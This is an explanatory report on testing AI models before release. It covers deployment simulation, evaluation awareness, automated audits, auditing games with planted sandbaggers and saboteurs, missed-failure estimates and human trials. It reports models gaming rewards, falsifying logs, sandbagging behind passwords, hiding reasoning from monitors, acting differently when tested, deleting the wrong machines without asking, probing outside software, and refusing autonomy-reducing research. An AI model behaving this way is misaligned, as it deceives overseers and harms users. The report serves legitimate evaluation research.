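The best-known result is that the simulation usually predicted correctly whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of 13 right (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the usual test 7 out of 10,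 a small difference on so few cases.

The 1.5 cut-off also depends on the outcome, which nobody knows before release. When the cases are selected by the size of the *forecast* change instead, the simulation still predicts the direction correctly in about 10 out of 12.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so anyone who knows roughly which are common can achieve a high correlation. For the 20 rates published for GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation works out at 0.88, compared with 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would persist.

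The team's registered comparison had a similar result. The simulation predicted 11 of the 20 misbehaviours more accurately than the old rates did, but it was no more accurate on average. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
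| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's clearest success was in forecasting lies about tools. Their rate tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Its error on emotional reliance is more worrying, because this is one of the few tracked behaviours that could lead to a delayed harm. The simulation predicted a slight fall in replies that encouraged reliance, but they became about two and a half times as common.

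Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the old GPT-5.2 rates for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and less accurate mainly where rates changed little. But a developer does not know in advance which rates will change substantially. When the simulation predicted a change of at least that factor, it was closer than the old rate to the true rate in only four of eight cases. A large predicted change is therefore worth investigating, even though it is a poor basis for a precise estimate.

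Comparing two simulations seems safer than comparing a simulation with a real rate, because errors that both simulations share partly cancel. The forecasts of direction used this method, as did OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with that model. The card predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

### Calculator hacking

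The largest miss was a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classifies it as reward hacking, in which a model learns a shortcut that earns reward in training without doing what its developers wanted.

The calculator hacking case is also the best evidence that simulation can reveal unforeseen misbehaviour. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. When they ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. However, the test was retrospective and covered only this behaviour, which was easy to find because it was the most common misalignment recorded in any of the models.

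For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The problem had more than tripled, but a developer relying on the forecast would have thought it was almost solved.

To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations now matched those in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the test environment. Differences in the test environment accounted for most of the error in calculator hacking and in most of the other bad forecasts. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT's users get. They have since fixed this.

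They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to old GPT-5.2 conversations with its replies to its own conversations. This comparison isolated the effect of changes in what users asked. With a perfect test environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This is encouraging, because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict its users. But the models were closely related and released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model could book flights for the first time, few users in the old conversations would have asked for that. They also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, so the most recent conversations are probably the best to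 replay.

Improving the simulation also makes its forecasts harder to check. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI changed its simulation so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future.

### How rare a misbehaviour the method can find

After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. To work out what this ruled out, they assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten unknown kinds to find. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% each. The threshold is the rate θ at which

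P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 conversations) = 0.005

This gives θ ≈ 0.003%, or one in 35,000. At that rate, a misbehaviour would appear 20 times on average. The rule of three would lower the bound to one in 233,000, but only for an auditor who could recognise an unfamiliar misbehaviour from one example. Even the assumption about ten examples has little support beyond calculator hacking.

ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion prompts a day, so a misbehaviour just below the threshold would happen about 70,000 times a day. OpenAI says its simulations could not be expected to measure known misbehaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, which would be 12,500 cases a day.

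Simulating more conversations lowers these limits, but only in proportion to the number added. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does with a model's answers. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. Neither approach would help if no old conversation contains the dangerous request. For example, a terrorist who first tries a chatbot because the new model is better at chemistry has left no conversation to replay. OpenAI therefore presents simulation as a supplement to red-teaming.

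### Models that recognise a test

A model is also less likely to detect that it is being tested in a simulation than in an ordinary test. Such evaluation awareness can make results misleading in either direction. The model may behave better than usual in response to signs that it is being graded, or worse in response to signs that the situation isn't real.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an example of each problem. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 41% of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence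 about the model's alignment.

The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite problem when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into outside software projects. An explicit ban on internet access cut this to 2 of 500 runs. The targets were all simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, so the institute could not tell whether Astra would attack real ones. It would be unwise to assume that it wouldn't, because models from other companies had caused real security incidents after wrongly describing parts of a real environment as simulated.

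Williams and colleagues measured how far simulation makes it harder for GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. They first asked a separate copy of the model to classify conversations as one or the other. It labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". This shows that ordinary tests are easy to recognise, but a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works.

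They therefore also searched the model's reasoning for direct statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from ordinary alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. The rate of metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, was 62% to 76% in the alignment tests and 0.12% in real use. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

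#### Awareness that a model does not mention

Measures like these depend on the model writing down any suspicion that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied an early version of OpenAI's o3 during training that aimed only to make it more capable. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

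In one test, which tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming then fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between that training and release, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had learned to keep its reasoning about oversight out of its written thoughts.

Results from Anthropic's models suggest that hidden awareness of being tested is common and can affect behaviour. Failure First, citing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate of unspoken awareness at about 29%. Longterm Wiki describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed related to suspicion of being tested. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This is fairly direct evidence that awareness had made the model look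 safer, although interfering with its internals might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested. Longterm Wiki describes what seems to be the same case, Apollo's attempt to assess Claude Opus 4.6.

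The problem extends beyond the largest companies' models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models from seven families and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, so reducing the overall rate of evaluation awareness alone may not make results more accurate.

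In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, says it might become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in traditional pre-deployment testing.

### Simulating an agent's tools

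Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and the result of each depends on files and online services that have changed since the original conversation. The developer also cannot safely let an unreleased model act on the live files and services.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. A judge model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

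The GPT-5.6 system card reports a simulation which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions within OpenAI more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of staff use found an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. The agreement between simulation and monitoring is encouraging, although some of the replayed tasks came from staff use of an earlier version of the same model. OpenAI still released the model because it judged that such behaviour remained rare.

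For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference is too large to be due to chance, but two other findings in the system card make it harder to interpret.

First, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI notes that the original traffic came from several models, and prefers to rely on the judge model, which mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also found a similar improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol after removing every task in which either model had mentioned a test, though this could not remove awareness that the models did not mention. Agents, at least, seem to notice simulation more often than GPT-5.2 did in chats.

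Second, the monitor judged misalignment partly from the model's reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore have occurred because the monitor missed more misbehaviour, not because the model behaved better.

### Whether outsiders can use the method

Only developers have recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested the method on public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

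*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in actual use, even though people had written the prompts more than a year before the model existed. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell much more for concealed uncertainty, where the model's reasoning shows doubts that its answer leaves out.

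WildChat is a poor guide to how agents behave. By one measure, prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six misbehaviours most closely tied to agentic work as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Public data lets outsiders compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge which responses were misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. This might mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about high-stakes behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that both methods mainly measure common faults such as made-up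 facts. GPT-5.4 might also favour OpenAI's models, although another OpenAI judge gave nearly the same ranking.

A government body such as CAISI could run this kind of test during a 30-day review. It would need the version the developer planned to release, because CAISI often receives versions with reduced safeguards, which would misbehave more than the public one. It would also need the developer's data on real use to check its forecasts. A regulator could instead require developers to submit their forecasts and frozen graders before release and report the observed rates afterwards. OpenAI's measurement period for GPT-5.4 ended three weeks after release, so the regulator could learn how accurate one set of forecasts was before receiving the next.

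## Open-ended audits: looking for harms that no test targets

Replaying old conversations shows how a new model handles situations that users have already brought to an earlier one. To see how it handles other situations, testers have to invent them. In an open-ended audit, human experts or another model test the new model in many invented situations and look for anything worrying, without deciding beforehand exactly what would count as a failure. Engineers also have methods for working out how a whole system could go wrong before anyone tests it.

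### Expert red-teaming

An expert red-teamer, such as a chemist or a professional hacker, uses each of the model's answers to choose the next attempt. A person can also follow up on something odd, even if it is unrelated to the original plan. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how experts at the UK's AI Security Institute examined a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. They looked for signs that models would sabotage safety research and found initial evidence that this one would not. But they also found that models often refused to help with research that reduces a model's autonomy.

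A successful attack shows that a failure is possible but, as Yang and colleagues point out, not how often it happens. If a red-teamer gets a dangerous answer on the 40th attempt, the failure rate is not one in 40, because each attempt built on the last. An unsuccessful attack may show only the attacker's limits. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing automated red-teamers either refuse or fail to get harmful results when they have to play malicious users, which makes the model under test look safer than it is.

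It is also hard to measure how open-ended a search has been. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a red-teaming system should discover new failures as well as run a fixed set of tests. It scores novelty, the distance between a successful prompt and known attacks, and coverage, the number of threat categories in which the system found a failure. But there are only six categories, all chosen in advance, and a novel prompt may produce a familiar harm in a new way. A system could score very well on both measures without finding any harm its designers had not thought of.

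### Automated auditors

Anthropic built Petri because the range of possible model behaviour had become too large for people to test by hand. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then writes the user's messages and invents the target model's tools and their results, so destructive actions do no real damage. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores each transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the most worrying ones. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

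The seeds are still a list, but of situations more than of failures, so an audit can find failures that nobody anticipated. When Anthropic tried 111 seeds on 14 models, it found a behaviour that few people would have included in a list of dangers. Some models working for fictional organisations tried to report their employers' wrongdoing without being asked, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

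An audit can also find failures that would rarely or never occur in practice. The models in this example had powerful tools, extensive information and explicit permission to act on their own. They reported wrongdoing much less when they had less autonomy. Asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't create these conditions, but giving an agent access to all of a business's email might. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that a model's absolute scores depend on how many of the seeds could provoke each behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. The scores are therefore mainly useful for comparing models.

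Evaluation awareness is a particular difficulty for Petri because its situations are invented. For the second version, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47%. But several models also took fewer unrequested drastic actions, probably because the opportunities for misconduct had become less obvious and some models overlooked them. A better score after such a change might therefore mean that the audit had become less effective at exposing misconduct.

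More recently, Anthropic added an option called Dish, which runs an audit with the instructions and software that the model would have in real use. In a separate study of coding audits, Anthropic found that giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the share of realism comparisons its transcripts won from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The original setting may have hidden little reward hacking, or the more realistic one may still have been too artificial to reveal it.

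*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Anthropic tool, which researchers can use to study a behaviour once an audit has found it. The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios that might provoke it, runs them and reports how often it appears. To test the tool, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to adopt ten different quirks, and Bloom distinguished nine of the altered models from the originals. The tenth quirk was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the original model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

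Bloom's rates apply only to its own scenarios and depend on which model runs them. One model had been altered to become steadily more peppy during a conversation. It scored only about one point higher than the original model on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the scenarios, but about six points higher when other models ran them.

### Testing the auditors with planted flaws

With a real model, nobody knows how many flaws an audit has missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw and testing whether auditors who have not been told about it can find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four human teams investigated a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

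Auditors did much worse in a harder game at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours to tell them apart and classified only one correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers.

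With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two right, the same score they would have got by accusing all five. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training anyway, since it can remove sandbagging that nobody has detected. They also warn that one team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. Because the other team had trained the sandbaggers to fool auditors, accidental sandbagging might be easier to find.

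Anthropic's own audit did better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two versions that did not sabotage it. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit from about 700 seeds. A researcher who normally takes part in these audits then had two hours to judge the models and got all five right, which someone guessing at random would do once in 32 attempts.

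Petri's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its judge had almost always marked the incriminating transcripts of the other two correctly, but averaging hid those marks among thousands of conversations, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. The researcher found these two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Developers therefore have good reason to publish more than average scores, and regulators have good reason to ask who read the transcripts. The two innocent models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, and the saboteurs' scores alone would have made them stand out against a released model.

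#### Detection rates on 56 models

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and used an AI agent as the auditor. They also trained the models not to confess. The behaviours include flattering users, trying to make them emotionally attached, and quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

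| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A way to push the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| A helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that gives the model plain text to continue | 58.0% |

Extra information sometimes made the agent perform worse. When it had read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and many of its questions were about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. In another case, the summaries directly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Haiku is a small model, and a stronger one might make fewer of these mistakes.

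The type of flaw mattered at least as much as the tools. The agent reliably found flattery and emotional bonding through ordinary conversation, because the models showed them in everyday answers. This suggests that an open-ended audit had a fair chance of noticing GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025. How the researchers had planted the behaviour also made a large difference. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a future frontier model with a flaw that arose on its own.

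#### Getting a model to describe its own flaws

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known habit, and trained a single small add-on that made every version describe its own habit when asked. They then attached the add-on to the AuditBench models, which they had not used in training. An agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, at least six percentage points above the other tools in their comparison but only one point above the best result in the table.

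The add-on also gave a weak signal on the two sandbaggers that the human auditors had missed. With it, these models described themselves as sandbagging in some way in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. On a copy of the model from the Marks experiment, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 planted habits but never the goal behind them.

When a habit was already present in the model from which the researchers had built the add-on, the rate of correct self-descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This may be the most relevant result for audits before release, since developers auditing a new frontier model may often have no earlier, flawless version to start from. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) improved the general approach by blending pairs of altered models to create more training examples, which raised the rate of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench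 by 4.7 percentage points.

All these auditors had hints that they would not have with a real model. The AuditBench agent knew that there was something to find, and the people looking for sandbaggers and saboteurs also knew what kind of misconduct to look for. An auditor without such hints might stop too early or follow the wrong lead, so success rates for unforeseen harms are probably lower.

### Estimating what remains undiscovered

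An auditor can estimate how much a search has missed from the failures it did find. If many kinds of failure turned up exactly once, there are probably many similarly rare kinds that the search only just missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, turns this idea into a number:

chance that the next sample shows a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / sample size

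To see why it works, suppose that each conversation shows at most one kind of failure, and write pᵢ for the chance that it shows kind i. The chance that n conversations all miss this kind is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is therefore the sum over all kinds of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The chance of seeing kind i exactly once in n conversations is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, and dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. This sum differs from the first only in using one conversation fewer, which makes almost no difference in a large sample.

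Suppose auditors read 10,000 conversations and find 6 kinds of failure exactly once each. The estimated chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is 6/10,000, or 0.06%. At a billion conversations a day, about 600,000 would contain a kind of failure that the audit had not seen. The estimate doesn't cover what the new failures are or how much harm they do, so they might all be trivial.

The estimate is also uncertain. Auditors could quite easily find 6 one-off kinds of failure even if such audits found 2 on average, or 13, so a fair range is roughly 0.02% to 0.13%. If the auditors had found no failures at all, the estimate would be zero, but a rate as high as 0.03% would still be plausible under the rule of three.

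Ecologists have long used such counts to estimate how many species they have not yet seen, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied the idea to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. He showed that even when a fuzzer has found no errors, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that one remains within the range of inputs the fuzzer can produce. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that certifiers could set a maximum for this remaining risk, and that testers could forecast how much it would fall with more testing.

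Researchers have also used the estimate in machine learning, though for other purposes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it to study facts that are missing from a model's training data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) comes closer to auditing by estimating how often a system will meet situations that appeared too rarely or never in its data. It also notes that machine learning researchers have made little explicit use of such methods to assess deployment risks.

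A regulator could ask an AI developer for a Good-Turing estimate, but would have to set rules for the calculation, because the result depends on which failures are counted as the same kind. If the auditors in the example grouped their six one-off failures into two broader kinds, each seen three times, the estimate would fall from 0.06% to zero without any change in the model. A developer would have a motive to group failures this way, so the regulator should define the categories or have someone other than the developer do the grouping.

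The estimate also depends on the sample. If the conversations come from Petri, it gives the chance that the next Petri conversation shows something new, which may be very different from the chance for a real conversation. Petri also ran each seed about three times in the sabotage audit, so a failure that always occurred with one particular seed would appear about three times, not once, and would not count towards the estimate. A random sample of replayed user conversations would avoid both problems, but the estimate would still cover only failures that a reader could recognise in a single conversation.

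### Structured hazard analysis

Engineers look for some of the remaining dangers by studying both a component and the system around it. In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson proposed a new way to explain accidents in complex systems, which she and John Thomas later developed into System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that STPA suits AI because harms arise among people, institutions and other software as well as in the model.

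The analysts start with hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to a loss under bad enough conditions, and turn each into a rule that the system must obey. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the example that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual abilities and autonomy. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, what actions each controller can take, and what feedback it receives. They list the actions that could be unsafe and work out how each might happen.

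For GPT-4o, the controllers would include the staff who approved updates, and their feedback would include test results. An unsafe action would be to approve an update that changed how the model treated users when no test measured that change. The analysts could find this gap without predicting that the model would become more flattering. That is easy to say in hindsight, though, and a large diagram might contain hundreds of such gaps.

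*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published plan for keeping an AI system under control. It concludes that the method can identify causes of failure that less structured analysis may miss, and notes that frontier AI companies did not describe any structured method of their own in detail. The result is encouraging, but a blinded test with planted hazards would be stronger evidence and would also show how many hazards the method missed.

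Hazard analysis has its clearest advantage with harms that come from many copies of a model acting at once. Suppose that most large employers use the same model to screen job applicants, and that it slightly undervalues people who have changed careers. Any single rejection might be defensible, so an auditor who read the transcripts one by one would probably see nothing wrong, even though the same people would be turned down almost everywhere. An analyst who included the whole job market in the diagram might notice that employers get no feedback about what happens to the people they reject. But the analyst would have to think of including the job market, and the developer might not know before release that employers would use the model this way.

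## Trials with people: testing for harms that take time to appear

A delayed harm is a change in the person who used the chatbot, and transcripts record only the conversations. Someone who has a chatbot draft every difficult email may get good drafts for a year, then find that they can no longer write one alone. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may get a courteous reply each time they raise the same false belief, and grow surer of it every week. A tester who read all of these conversations could not tell whether the two people would have got worse without the chatbot. To find out, researchers have to follow people over time and compare them with similar people who used a different chatbot, or none.

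It is hard to tell cause from effect by only observing people over time. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, a rise in social chatbot use predicted a rise in loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, the significant link ran the other way, and people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups by chance.

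### Trials that give people a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They assigned people to nine groups, each with one mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it. The assigned groups did not differ significantly on any of these. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse in every group, but perhaps only because people who were already struggling talked to it more.

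This is weak evidence that chatbots are harmless. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they could only compare different kinds of chatbot use. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished, and those who left may have been the ones who found the chatbot upsetting or dull. The trial was also small. Comparing one third of the finishers with another gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (the typical spread of scores between people), and later trials found smaller effects, of 0.1 to 0.2.

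The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from acting cold and formal to acting very eager for a relationship. They also varied whether people talked about their feelings or about UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They enrolled 2,028 British adults and asked them to talk to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 completed the trial, and drop-out did not differ between the groups.

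At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, this lead had shrunk to 4 points, but the difference in attachment had grown. People with warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended, and their sadness rose faster over the month. They also became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had only one conversation, and its warmth made no significant difference to such plans a month later. A one-session test would have detected the warm versions' appeal but missed most of these later effects.

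The AI's warmth had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health over four weeks. People who discussed their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had a single conversation, so the difference may have arisen because discussing policy did people some good. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session and four-week trials.

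*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were almost as inclined to take a problem to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, although they spent as much time with other people as before.

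Chatbots can also help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, an app built to improve wellbeing, in which loneliness fell in both groups but faster among people who had the app. The direction of the effect depends on the product, so a regulator could not assume it from a trial of a different product.

### A trial that takes the chatbot away

Most people who would join a trial today already use chatbots, so giving them another one changes little. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested taking AI away. The researchers recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services. One group gave up AI for two weeks and the other for a single day.

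The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, and two weeks after the trial the difference was 0.16. They also met more people face to face, and some described asking relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked the chatbot. Their mood did not change significantly. Loneliness fell more among people who had had their accounts longer, but the reduction did not depend on how many minutes a day they used AI. We would expect this pattern if the harm builds up slowly, although people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

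There are several reasons for caution. In the two-week group 86% of people completed the final survey, against 74% in the one-day group, probably in part because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. The effect would disappear entirely only if the extra people who left the one-day group fared about three-quarters of a standard deviation better than those who stayed. That is unlikely, but a smaller difference could have inflated the result. Everyone also knew which group they were in. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the others did, but the ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference. If people misjudged their AI use, they may have misjudged their loneliness too.

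Researchers have studied loss of skill less. Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked people how competent they felt, and those who had gone without AI for two weeks scored 0.18 standard deviations higher at the follow-up. But people can feel competent without being able to do the work, so a proper test would give them the same task, without AI, before and after several months of using it.

### What drug regulators ask for

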